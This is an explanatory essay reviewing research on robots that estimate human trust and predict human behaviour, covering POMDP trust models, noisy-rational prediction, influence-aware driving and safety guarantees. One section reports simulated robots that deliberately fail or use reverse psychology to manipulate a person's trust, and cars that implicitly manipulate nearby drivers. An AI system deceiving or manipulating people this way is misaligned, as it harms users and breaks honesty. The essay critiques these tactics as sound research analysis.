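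A state is a quantity that sums up everything in the past that still affects what happens next. One example is a car's sideways speed, which engineers estimate from other measurements when they have no sensor for it. Trust has a similar role, because it depends on the machine's past performance and affects whether the person relies on the machine next. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) uses trust as a compact substitute for the whole history between a person and a robot. If a robot attempts to pick up five objects, and each attempt ends in success, failure or the person stepping in, there are 243 possible sequences of outcomes. The paper's model replaces the sequence with a single number from 1 to 7.

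No sensor measures how much an operator trusts the automation, and repeatedly asking the operator to rate that trust would interrupt the work. Engineers therefore infer it from what the operator does.

### Calibrated trust

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, and trust is only one of its causes. For example, an operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to switch it on.

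Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, also called overreliance, in which people rely on automation that can't handle the situation. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* didn't intervene when their automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

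The right amount of trust also depends on the consequences of a mistake. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which people searched simulated buildings, half of which contained gunmen. A robot looked first and recommended light or heavy armour, and it was right 70% of the time. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but anyone who met gunmen in light armour lost another 20 seconds.

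When this robot recommends light armour, there is still a 30% chance of gunmen. Following the advice takes 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average, compared with 7 for wearing heavy armour. Someone with no other information should therefore reject every recommendation of light armour, even though the robot is usually right. The advice is worth following only if the robot is right more than 80% of the time. The participants didn't know how often the robot was wrong.

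### One update of a belief about trust

Akash's team modelled these people with a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the latest action. "Partially observable" means that the controller has evidence about the state but can't measure it directly.

| Part of the model | In the armour experiment |
| --- | --- |
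| States | Trust is low or high; workload is low or high |
| Actions | The robot's recommendation, whether its last one was right, and how much information it displays |
| Observations | Whether the person follows the recommendation, and how long they take to decide |
| Transition probabilities | The chance that trust or workload changes after each action |
| Reward | Penalties, in seconds, for poor choices of armour and slow decisions |

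The controller can choose only the amount of information. It keeps a belief, which is the probability of each state, and updates it after every decision:

b′(s′) ∝ p(o | s′) × Σ p(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Here b is the old belief, b′ the new one, a the action and o the observation. The sum over the old states s gives the predicted probability of each new state s′. The first factor weights that prediction by how well s′ explains what the person did, and the results are scaled to add up to one.

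For trust alone, the fitted model starts with an 87% chance that a person's trust is high. This example assumes that the robot's last recommendation was wrong and that, in this situation, high trust stays high with probability 0.7 and low trust becomes high with probability 0.3. These two probabilities are made up, and the other numbers come from the fitted model. The chance that trust is high before the person decides is then 0.87 × 0.7 + 0.13 × 0.3 = 0.65.

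The person then rejects the recommendation. People with high trust do this 2.1% of the time, and people with low trust 99.7% of the time. Multiplying these rates by the prior chances of high and low trust gives 0.65 × 0.021 = 0.014 and 0.35 × 0.997 = 0.349, so the chance of high trust falls from 65% to 0.014 / (0.014 + 0.349), or about 4%. If the person had followed the recommendation, the chance would have risen above 99%.

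The model's estimate of trust depends almost entirely on one decision, so it is little more than a record of whether the person agreed last time. This is a weakness because people also reject advice for reasons other than distrust. When the advice was to wear light armour, rejecting it was the better choice. In the fitted model, trust was also much more likely to be high after a recommendation of heavy armour, when needless caution wasted only 4 seconds. The estimate seems to mix trust in the robot with the wish to avoid being shot.

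### Bottles first, wine glass last

Chen's team tested a robot arm that planned its actions around a person's trust in it. The arm cleared three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reached for an object, the person could let it continue or move the object themselves.

| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
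| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers built the model using data from 222 people, who watched videos of the robot online and rated their trust after each object. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and it fell furthest when it had been high. People stepped in most often for the glass, and less often when they trusted the robot. However, adding trust to the model of people's decisions required three more parameters and improved its log-likelihood only from −156.4 to −153.4, which is weak evidence for the larger model.

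The experiment compared two robots. One ignored trust and reached for the glass first, because it was worth the most. The other started with the bottles, which people let it handle even when they doubted it, and left the glass until last. Both robots always succeeded, so the team lost points whenever a person stepped in.

| Trust-planning robot compared with the other | Online videos | Real robot |
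| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants in each condition | 101 and 100 | 10 and 10 |
| Interventions on the can | 54% lower | 100% lower |
| Interventions on the glass | 31% lower | 71% lower |
| Difference in total reward | F(1,199) = 7.81, p = 0.006 | F(1,18) = 11.22, p = 0.004 |
| Variation in reward explained by the choice of robot | 4% | 38% |

The last row follows from the F values. The effect was small online and large in the laboratory, though the laboratory figure is very uncertain because it comes from 20 people.

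The experiment didn't include a third robot that always started with the bottles without estimating trust. Such a robot might have done just as well, since most of the benefit seems to come from the order of the objects. The results are good evidence that a robot should earn trust on easy tasks before it attempts risky ones, but they provide little evidence about whether it needs to track each person's trust.

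### Changing how much the robot displays

In the armour experiment, the controller chose among three displays. The low-transparency display showed only the robot's report and recommendation. The medium one added a bar showing how much danger the robot had detected, and the high one also included seven thermal images from inside the building. More information helps people catch the robot's mistakes, but it takes time to read.

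Akash and colleagues fitted their model to data from 196 people, who each did three missions of 15 buildings, with a fixed display in each. They then calculated three adaptive policies, which weighted correct decisions at 0.50, 0.91 or 0.95 and speed at the remainder. In one test, 100 people did one mission with the high display throughout, one with the 0.50 policy and one with the 0.95 policy. In another, 97 people used the 0.91 policy, a fixed medium display and a fixed high display.

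People made the best decisions with the fixed high display, but they made them slowly. All three adaptive policies fell between the fixed low and fixed high displays in both decision quality and response time. The 0.91 policy led to better decisions than the fixed medium display, but people took longer. The researchers plot the averages without giving effect sizes. They found clear differences among the six conditions (χ²(6) = 229.62 for decisions and 230.07 for response time), but these include the fixed low and high displays, which would differ anyway.

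A result between the two extremes doesn't show that estimating trust helped, because a display that switched between low and high at random would also produce one. A fairer test would give a second group the same mixture of displays in an order unrelated to their behaviour. The experiment does give designers a way to trade accuracy against speed by adjusting one number.

### New tasks and new people

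The fitted numbers don't carry over well. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) fitted a similar hidden-trust model to 16 people working with a delivery robot and estimated a 94% chance that a person started with low trust, compared with 13% for the armour robot. The delivery researchers suggest that their participants' age and the robot's failures during practice may explain the low starting point. A controller that used one study's figure for the other study's participants would at first misjudge most people's trust.

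In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) directly studied how trust carries over from one task to another. Their 32 participants watched a real robot do household tasks and a simulated car drive and park. In each setting, they saw two successes or two failures, then rated on a seven-point scale how much they trusted the machine to do other tasks.

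Trust transferred mostly between similar tasks. After the household demonstrations, trust ratings differed from the rating for the observed task by an average of 0.28 points for tasks of the same kind, such as picking up another object, and 1.78 for a different kind, such as moving around the room. Transfer also depended on difficulty. After people saw the car succeed, their trust differed from that for the observed task by 1.25 points for easier tasks and 2.43 for harder ones. Failures, by contrast, seemed to lower trust more in harder tasks, but that result was inconclusive.

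A single number can't represent how an operator's trust varies between tasks. Soh and colleagues instead modelled trust as a function of the task, so that a success raises trust most for tasks with similar descriptions. Their models predicted ratings for new tasks and new people better than earlier models that used one number. This is the most encouraging result on generalisation in this area, though each person saw only two demonstrations and had nothing at stake.

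People also differ in how their trust changes. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) describes three types. The trust of "Bayesian decision makers" follows the robot's performance and then settles, that of "oscillators" swings up and down, and "disbelievers" stay distrustful. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) found 91 Bayesian decision makers, 14 oscillators and 25 disbelievers. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022) found that disbelievers were less extroverted and agreeable, and expected less of the robot from the start. A model of the average person would keep predicting that disbelievers will come to trust a robot that performs well.

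One solution is to fit a separate model to each person. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, did this for 16 people in a driving simulator, using about eight minutes of driving from each. Their equation for trust is:

T(k+1) = a × T(k) + b × d(k) + c

T is trust at each second, and d is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. The constant a sets how long earlier trust lasts, b sets how much a construction zone changes trust, and c sets its drift. Perceived risk and workload have equations of the same form. The modelled driver uses the automation when trust or workload is above a personal threshold, or when perceived risk is below another. Most people's use of the automation followed trust, perceived risk or both, and workload mattered for only one person. Tracking trust alone would therefore give wrong predictions of when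 some drivers use the automation. The researchers fitted each model to the whole drive, so the results show that the equations can describe a person's behaviour, but not whether they can predict it.

### Do questionnaires, behaviour and sensors agree?

Even two questionnaires about trust can give different results. Soh's team also gave people a general questionnaire about trust in the robot. Its scores correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with trust in tasks of the same kind and difficulty as the ones people had watched, but at only 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in a different kind of task. A general score therefore explains at most about a third of the variation in trust when the robot does a different kind of task.

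Questionnaires and behaviour can also diverge. In the table-clearing experiment, people stepped in much less often with the trust-planning robot, yet their average trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two robots. Chen and colleagues think this is partly because early successes raise trust more than later ones, so people who let the other robot take the glass first gained a lot of trust at once. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which people took a questionnaire measuring complacency about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and low scorers detected 18.7%, so a designer who used the questionnaire to decide whom to warn would have chosen the wrong people.

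Physiological signals are attractive because a machine can record them continuously. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) mentions earlier attempts to estimate trust from brain activity, skin conductance and eye movements. But a sensor reading doesn't measure trust directly, so researchers must first link it to questionnaire answers or behaviour, and any faults in that measure also affect the estimate. Fear and effort also affect heart rate and skin conductance. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) recorded heart rate, skin conductance, brain activity and gaze from drivers in a simulator, but their paper doesn't analyse the recordings. None of these experiments compares questionnaires, behaviour and physiological signals in the same people, so it remains unclear how far the three measure the same thing.

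### A robot that fails on purpose

A machine that can estimate trust can also plan to change it, and the highest-scoring plan may be dishonest. Chen's team simulated a table-clearing robot that dropped the wine glass 90% of the time. The best plan began with the can, to see whether the person would step in. If they didn't, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles so that they would trust it less and move the glass themselves. This plan earned an average reward of −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a plan that maximised trust. The researchers never tested the deliberate failures on people.

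The person in this example keeps the glass but wrongly believes that the robot can't lift a bottle. Guo, Shi and Yang found a worse case in a simulation similar to the armour task. They assumed that people who distrust a robot do the opposite of what it recommends. If trust is at 0.2, a robot that honestly recommends protective gear gets the person to wear it 20% of the time, whereas one that recommends against it gets them to wear it 80% of the time. When that advice turns out to be wrong, trust falls further, so reverse psychology works even better. *ToP-ToM* (2023) reports that a robot trained for a game of cheating also used reverse psychology when its training ignored trust.

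Guo and colleagues propose adding a bonus to the reward whenever the robot gains trust, with the largest bonuses early. This removed the trick in their simulation with little loss of performance. But the bonus rewards trust whether or not it is warranted, and for the robot that kept dropping the glass, maximising trust led to worse results.

Another reply is that Chen's robot arm failed on purpose only because it couldn't speak and had no better way to communicate. A machine that can say "I will probably drop this" has much less need to fail on purpose.

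The armour experiment suggests that a better remedy is to let the controller choose only among accurate displays and to reward it for the person's good decisions instead of their trust. The resulting policies tended to show more information when trust was probably too high. A controller can still mislead by leaving things out, and in one situation the low-transparency display was the best at keeping trust high. But even a display that never changes affects trust, so a designer can't avoid influencing the user. It seems reasonable to ask that this influence give people a more accurate idea of what the machine can do.

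Asking users how they feel won't show whether a design meets that standard. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026), people in a driving simulator encountered a merging automated car 20 times with each of three controllers, including one built for trust and one for influence. They rated their comfort, their trust and how well they could anticipate the car. Such ratings can reveal influence that people dislike but not manipulation that works, because a person whose trust the car had raised without good reason would report high trust.

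### Adjusting the automation to the driver

Recent work aims to adjust both what the automation displays and how much it does. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* simulates a driver in ACT-R, the cognitive architecture behind Salvucci's driver model. An algorithm queries the simulated driver and condenses its responses into a model with 13 states. A second program searches for a control strategy that prevents the car from hitting the one in front, whatever the driver in this model does.

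The automation normally accepts the driver's choice of acceleration, gives a hint if the gap becomes risky, and brakes if the danger is serious. It chooses among these three levels using the distance and time to the car ahead, not an estimate of the driver's attention or trust. The human model is used to check that the strategy is safe rather than to adapt it to a particular driver's state. The safety guarantee holds only for the condensed model, and no real person has driven with the system.

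In *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2026) focus on estimating a driver's trust, perceived risk and workload. Their method gives a range of possible values instead of a probability, and updates the range every second according to whether the driver is using the automation. The driver's answers to occasional questions narrow the range further. In a simulator experiment with 20 people, they used the first part of each drive to fit a personal model, then estimated the three states during the rest. They suggest that a driver who trusts the car too much could get an earlier request to take over.

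For 11 of the 14 people with listed results, the estimated range agreed with at least 75% of the person's own later reports. Each person gave only a few reports, so 75% may mean three out of four. Some ranges were also easy to match, with one covering 38% of all possible values on average. The estimates still helped predict whether a driver would be using the automation. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions scored 0.74 at 15 seconds ahead and 0.82 at a minute ahead, compared with 0.67 and 0.68 for the same model without updates during the drive.

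The researchers didn't use the estimates to adjust the automation, but left that for later work. The simulated car never made a mistake, so the data can't show how the method would perform with a driver who trusts a faulty system. Three of the 20 participants never switched between manual and automated driving while their training data was being collected, so the method couldn't build models of them. The same would happen in a real car with any driver who turned the automation on and trusted it enough never to turn it off.

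## Robots that predict people as approximately rational

A robot that shares a room with people has to predict their movements a few seconds ahead, often without earlier recordings of them. Even a good estimate of someone's trust in the robot doesn't predict which way they will step round it in a corridor. Many roboticists start by assuming that people are trying to get somewhere and usually choose a sensible route.

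### Better actions more often

The noisy-rational model turns this assumption into probabilities. It gives every action a value, Q, which measures how well the action serves the person's goal. The probability of action a is then:

P(a) = e^(β × Q(a)) / Σ e^(β × Q(a′))

The sum covers all the available actions, so the probabilities add up to one. The rationality parameter, β, sets how reliably the person picks the best action. Every action is equally likely when β is zero, and the person almost never makes a mistake when β is very large.

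Suppose a person has two actions whose values differ by 1. With a β of 5, the model predicts that the person will choose the better one 99% of the time, and with a β of 0.1, 52% of the time. The prediction depends only on the product of β and the difference in value, so the model implies that people often choose an action that is slightly worse but seldom one that is much worse.

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, apply the model to a small quadcopter in a room where a person is walking. A step's value is the negative of the sum of its length and the straight-line distance left to the person's goal. For someone 5 metres from a door, a one-metre step towards it has a value of −5, a step sideways about −6.1 and a step away −7. Standing still also has a value of −5, because the formula counts distance, not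 time. A sideways step is about 60,000 times less likely than a step towards the door with a β of 10, but only 5% less likely with a β of 0.05.

The model needs a list of places people might be going but no training data, so a robot can use it in a new building on its first day there.

### Lowering confidence after a surprise

The predictions go wrong when people have a reason for their movements that the model leaves out. In one of Fisac and colleagues' examples, a person walks round a coffee spill that the drone can't detect. If β is fixed at 10, the model treats each sideways step as very unlikely and keeps predicting that the next will be straight ahead. In their illustration, the drone stays on course and comes dangerously close to the person.

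To remedy this, Fisac and colleagues treat β as a measure of confidence in the model and re-estimate it after every step. Their robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule, as the trust models do for trust. The IEEE Road Map also calls for human models that come with a measure of confidence.

A single action can substantially change the predictions of a robot that considers only two values of β, 5 and 0.1. Suppose the robot starts with a 90% belief that β is 5, and the person then takes the worse of two actions whose values differ by 1. The probability of this choice is 0.67% if β is 5 and 47.5% if it is 0.1. The belief that β is 5 therefore falls to (0.9 × 0.0067) / (0.9 × 0.0067 + 0.1 × 0.475), or about 11%. The predicted chance that the person will take the better action next time falls from 95% to 58%.

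Confidence returns more slowly. After that one surprise, the person has to take the better action seven times in a row before the belief is back to 90%. Fisac and colleagues also give older observations less weight, so an odd step doesn't affect the predictions forever.

When confidence is low, the predicted positions spread out in all directions, so the drone's planner has to allow for more of them. It rejects any point on a path where the estimated chance of a collision is above 1%. The robot learns only that its predictions have become unreliable, not that there is a spill.

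To test the method, the researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone that had to cross the same space. They compared the adaptive β with fixed values of 10 and 0.05.

| What the model left out | Distance from the person | Travel time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| A coffee spill | Largest with adaptive β | Shortest with adaptive β |
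| One of the person's three destinations | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter with adaptive β |

In the spill experiment, the drone with a fixed low confidence went closer to people than the adaptive one, even though low confidence is supposed to make it careful. The 1% limit may explain this. The room was 3.66 metres square, and a collision meant that the drone was inside a 0.3-metre square around the person. If the prediction spreads evenly over the floor, the chance of a collision at any point is 0.7%, before any allowance for errors in following the path. For a robot that cannot predict where the person will be, every path could therefore fall within the limit.

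The results support adapting β over fixing it at either extreme, but the experiment didn't include a moderate fixed value such as 1. The walkers also couldn't react to the drone, because they were recorded without it.

Fisac and colleagues describe the safety guarantee as probabilistic. They calculate a worst-case limit on how far the drone can stray from its planned path, for example in wind, and combine it with predictions of the person's movement. To save time, they take the highest collision probability at any single moment as the probability for the whole path. If the probability were 1% at each of five moments, the true figure could be as high as 5%, but the method would still give 1%. They accept this underestimate because the drone keeps replanning as it flies.

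*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to up to five real people in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room. Its program simulates 8,192 possible walks for each person at once on a graphics processor, and can update one person's prediction 125 times a second. This let the robot move at up to 1.1 metres per second, whereas Fisac and colleagues' drone planned its flights at 0.25 metres per second.

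At first the robot was too cautious, because the predictions for several people covered most of the free floor. The researchers solved this by ruling out fast movement for anyone the camera saw standing still. That frees a lot of space, but people standing still sometimes set off without warning. Lu and colleagues report near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and the people. They also noticed that people often changed their path in response to the robot, which the model doesn't allow for.

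### When the prediction changes the person

Fisac and colleagues assume that the person ignores the robot. This is reasonable for a tiny drone meant to keep out of the way, but less so for a car. Other drivers may not leave a gap until an automated car begins to move over, so a car that assumes they ignore it may wait a long time to change lanes.

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, include the driver's reaction in the car's plan. For each plan u that the car might carry out, the model predicts the driver's best response h(u), and the car chooses the plan with the best result for itself:

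h(u) = the response h that maximises R_H(u, h)

car's plan = the plan u that maximises R_A(u, h(u))

Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* models an autonomous car and a human driver, each with its own reward function. The driver's reward is a weighted sum of features such as the distances to other cars and to the edges of the lane. The researchers learn the weights from people in a driving simulator, assuming that these people drive approximately as well as they can by their own standards. The model treats the interaction as a leader–follower game, in which the car moves first and the driver responds.

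The optimisation produced the car's tactics, which nobody had programmed. The car merges in front of a driver to make them slow down, and blocks two lanes to make them move into a third. At a junction, it backs up slightly so that the driver will go first. In a lane change shown on Sadigh and colleagues' poster, a car that treats the driver as a moving obstacle merges behind them, while one that predicts the driver's reaction merges ahead and relies on them to brake. In a user study, the tactics tended to have the planned effect on people.

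The car can also move in ways that help it learn about another driver. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes a car that edges forward at a junction to see whether the other driver lets it through. This gave better estimates of driving style and attention than watching passively.

However, safety now depends on the driver reacting as predicted. Suppose the car merges 10 metres in front of a driver who is travelling 5 metres per second faster. If the driver starts braking after 1 second, a gentle 2.5 m/s² is enough to avoid a collision. After 1.5 seconds, the driver must brake at 5 m/s², and after 2 seconds the cars have already collided. If the car had merged behind, the driver wouldn't have had to do anything. The equation also assumes the driver knows more than a real driver would, because h(u) is the best response to the car's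 whole plan, and a real driver sees only the part the car has carried out so far.

A prediction is hard to check when it changes what the robot does. If a self-driving car predicts that a driver won't yield and therefore merges behind them, nobody learns whether the driver would have yielded. The car's records will contain plenty of evidence about drivers it expected to yield, and very little about the others.

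Drivers may also change their habits over months. If automated cars regularly cut in on the assumption that people will brake, some people will probably start closing the gap. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warns that such planners are making cars more aggressive, and proposes making them account for courtesy towards other drivers. It finds that courtesy also helps explain how people drive in recorded traffic. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) acknowledges that a car optimising its own reward can implicitly manipulate the driver next to it.

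*Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) compared three kinds of automated car at ambiguous junctions in a virtual-reality driving simulator. People had better experiences with a car that responded to their behaviour than with one that always yielded or one that never did. The study measured how people felt during an experiment, so it doesn't show how they would drive after a year among such cars.

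### Why behaviour doesn't reveal what people want

Sadigh and colleagues work out a driver's reward from the driver's behaviour, which engineers call inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can never settle what the reward is. Their argument has six steps:

1. What people do depends on what they want (the reward) and on how they turn it into actions (the planner). The planner includes all their biases and mistakes.
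2. A robot can observe only what people do. To be generous, suppose it knows exactly what a person would do in every situation.
3. For any reward at all, there is some planner that turns it into exactly that behaviour.
4. The behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward.
5. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest.
6. To choose between explanations, the robot therefore needs assumptions that no amount of observation can supply.

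The person who walked round the coffee spill makes the third step easier to see. All four of these explanations fit the walk perfectly:

| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
| --- | --- |
| To reach the door with dry shoes | Sensibly, with occasional mistakes |
| Nothing | By following a fixed habit |
| To take exactly the steps they took | Perfectly |
| To stand in the spill and never reach the door | By always doing the worst thing for their own goal |

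Watching the person on another day, with the door in a different place, might rule out one habit, but a longer list of habits would fit both days.

The fifth step is surprising because scientists normally resolve this kind of ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the fixed-habit explanation contains almost nothing else, so it is close to the shortest possible. The explanation in which the person always does the worst thing is only slightly longer than the sensible one, because it just adds one minus sign to the reward and another to the planner.

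The sensible explanation needs more detail, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of people's mistakes would have to include such facts. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation needs more detail, but they don't prove it and call it a conjecture. The proofs also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character.

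How much this matters depends on the robot's job. All four explanations predict the same walk, so a drone that only has to avoid the person doesn't need to choose between them. A powered wheelchair that helps its user steer must choose, because if the last explanation is correct, it should head for the spill.

There are good replies, including one from Armstrong and Mindermann themselves. People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that engineers could build into a robot. As long as β is above zero, the noisy-rational model already assumes that better actions are more likely than worse ones, which excludes a person who always does the opposite of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this particular assumption too strong, because people's mistakes follow patterns and aren't just noise.

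More data can help once some assumptions are in place. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) mentions research by Siddharth Reddy and colleagues on people who have a mistaken idea of how a machine moves. Learning that mistaken idea along with the reward made the inferred reward more accurate. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations of several similar tasks, and concluded that this was difficult without some prior knowledge of the biases. Asking people what they want also provides data, but their answers are behaviour too, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people give different accounts of their values when the order of the questions changes.

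### How far a wrong model misleads

If a robot will always need assumptions about how people err, and those assumptions will never be exactly right, its designers need to know how much a small error in them matters. Hong and colleagues proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one on this question.

A human model can be arbitrarily close to the truth and still lead to a very wrong conclusion about what the person wants. In one example, someone picks a point on a line from 0 to 1. A number θ describes their preference, with a low θ meaning that they prefer points near 0. The person behaves exactly as the robot's model predicts, except that if θ is below 0.001, they are a billion times more likely to pick a point inside one tiny interval.

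The interval can be so narrow that the person almost never chooses a point in it, which makes the model almost perfect overall. But suppose the robot observes only one choice, and it falls in that interval, near 1. The robot infers that the person prefers points near 1, while anyone who knew about the quirk would see overwhelming evidence that the person prefers points near 0.

Real people are unlikely to have a quirk at exactly the points that a robot happens to observe. The encouraging result excludes such cases by assuming that probabilities change smoothly with preferences (technically, that they are strongly log-concave in θ). Roughly, if an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, it must not become attractive again later. Under this assumption:

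average squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) × D

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the predicted action probabilities are from the true ones, averaged over the situations the person gets into. The constant c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on preferences. If c is 1 and D is 0.02, the typical error in θ is at most 0.2. To halve that limit, engineers have to cut D to a quarter, because the formula limits the squared error.

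Hong and colleagues conclude that improving the human model will steadily improve the inferred reward. But the formula only sets an upper limit on the error, and lowering that limit doesn't guarantee a lower error each time. Their experiments provide some of the missing evidence. They simulated people who underestimate how often their movements go astray, people who care too much about immediate rewards, and people who are still learning the task. In each case, a smaller error in the human model went with a smaller error in the inferred reward.

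The researchers also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player tries to land a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The robot had to infer the pad's position from their flights. Its estimate steadily improved as the researchers changed its model of the player, step by step, from a near-perfect one to one that flew like these ten people.

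That is encouraging for the method, but the test had two limitations. The "human" was a program trained to imitate the ten people's pooled flights, so it left out the differences between them. The researchers also moved the model in a straight line towards the correct one, whereas engineers who don't know the correct model may improve one part and make another worse.

Mistaking the kind of irrationality a person has is more serious than slightly misjudging its degree. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various kinds of irrationality and compared two robots, one that knew the right kind and one that always used the noisy-rational model. Using the wrong model did far more damage than the irrationality itself. For example, a short-sighted person can see only the nearer of two rewards and goes to it. A robot using the noisy-rational model assumes that the person saw both, and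 infers that the farther one can't be much better. More data of the same sort wouldn't correct this, because the person would make the same choice every time.

The two papers don't conflict, because a short-sighted person's choices can be far from the noisy-rational model's predictions, and Hong and colleagues promise accuracy only when choices and predictions are close. Lowering β after a surprise doesn't solve the problem, because it makes the robot less certain of its predictions without showing it what the person can't see.

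### Guarantees that need less from the model

Engineers can also make a robot's safety depend less on predicting people correctly. Three common approaches replace a detailed model of human behaviour with a weaker assumption.

| Approach | Assumption about the person | Guarantee | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-case reachability | A top speed | The robot's path avoids every place that the person could reach | There may be no such path |
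| Safety filter | Usually the same | The robot can always still stop or get away in time | It overrides the planner, often for people who were no threat |
| Conformal prediction | New people behave like those in the recordings | The person stays inside the predicted area at least, say, 90% of the time | It needs many recordings, and the guarantee lapses if behaviour changes |

Reachability analysis works out everywhere a person could be at each future moment, regardless of their goals or rationality. In Lu and colleagues' room, a person standing in the middle could reach about four fifths of the floor within the three seconds that the researchers predicted ahead. This assumes the person walks at 1.42 metres per second, which Lu and colleagues give as a typical speed, and so could reach any point within 4.3 metres. With several people in the room, no path would be safe by this standard, and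 the robot would have to stay where it was.

Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the freezing robot problem in 2010. They argued that better predictions of each person wouldn't solve it in a dense crowd, because people get through crowds by making room for each other. A robot that ignores this cooperation will find every path blocked and stop, but to rely on it, the robot again needs a model of people. Stopping isn't always safe, either, because a robot that stops in a hospital corridor is an obstacle.

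A safety filter lets an ordinary planner drive the robot and overrides it only when the next command would make it impossible to stop or escape in time. A robot moving at 1 m/s that can brake at 1 m/s² takes one second and half a metre to stop, during which a person walking towards it covers 1.42 metres. The filter therefore has to start braking when the person is a little over 1.9 metres away. Allowing for someone running at 3 m/s increases that distance to 3.5 metres, and in a room 5.4 metres wide the robot would brake almost constantly. So even a worst-case guarantee includes a small human model, the person's assumed top speed. The guarantee also covers only the robot stopping in time, and a person can still walk into it once it has stopped.

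Conformal prediction takes any method of predicting people and measures how wrong it usually is. Suppose engineers have recordings of 99 walks that they didn't use to build the method. For each walk, they note the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions. The 90th smallest of these distances becomes the radius of a circle around every future prediction. If the next walker comes from the same population as the other 99, there is at least a 90% chance that they stay inside the circles. The guarantee holds even for a poor prediction method, but the circles will be larger.

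A robot that meets hundreds of people a day needs a guarantee much higher than 90%, and a 99.9% guarantee requires at least 999 recordings. The guarantee is an average over everyone. If one person in ten uses a wheelchair and moves differently from the rest, a robot could be wrong about every wheelchair user and still meet a 90% target. The recordings also have to show people near a robot that behaves like the new one. Adding the circles changes the robot's paths, which changes how people react, so the old recordings may no longer apply.

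Newer systems try to combine a detailed prediction with a safety guarantee that holds even when the prediction is wrong. Schaefer, Oleynikova and colleagues (2025) do this for a small drone in *HumanHalo*, using a learned model of how the human body moves. They report that the drone flew safely in tight spaces without excessive caution, even when the predictions were imperfect.

### Where accuracy matters

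Markkula and Dogar suggest that a human model needs to be accurate only about the aspects of behaviour that affect whether the interaction succeeds. In a tea-making experiment they describe, people worked well with a robot only if they could quickly understand its movements, so a model of that understanding was useful. A model of how people move their arms would have made no difference there, although such a model was essential for another robot that handed people dishes.

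One proposed thought experiment covers situations that people already handle among themselves, such as following a car and merging. The other drivers on a road are replaced with simplified models, and the test is how much they could be simplified before your own drive turned out differently.

Suppose an automated car follows another car, both travelling at 100 km/h, and the automated car reacts after half a second and brakes at 7 m/s². The gap it needs depends on the hardest braking it predicts from the driver ahead.

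| Hardest braking expected | Gap needed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 m/s² | 0.15 m |
| 2 m/s² | 0.35 m |
| 4 m/s² | 1.2 m |
| 7 m/s² | 14 m |
| 9 m/s² | 26 m |

Predicting ordinary braking wrongly by a factor of two, as 1 m/s² instead of 2 m/s² or the reverse, changes the gap by 20 centimetres. Leaving out emergency stops makes the gap at least 12 metres too short, even if the model predicts ordinary braking exactly. This agrees with Markkula and Dogar, who think a simple model may be good enough for car-following if it includes the rare extremes. Such a model doesn't have to explain why the driver ahead braked.

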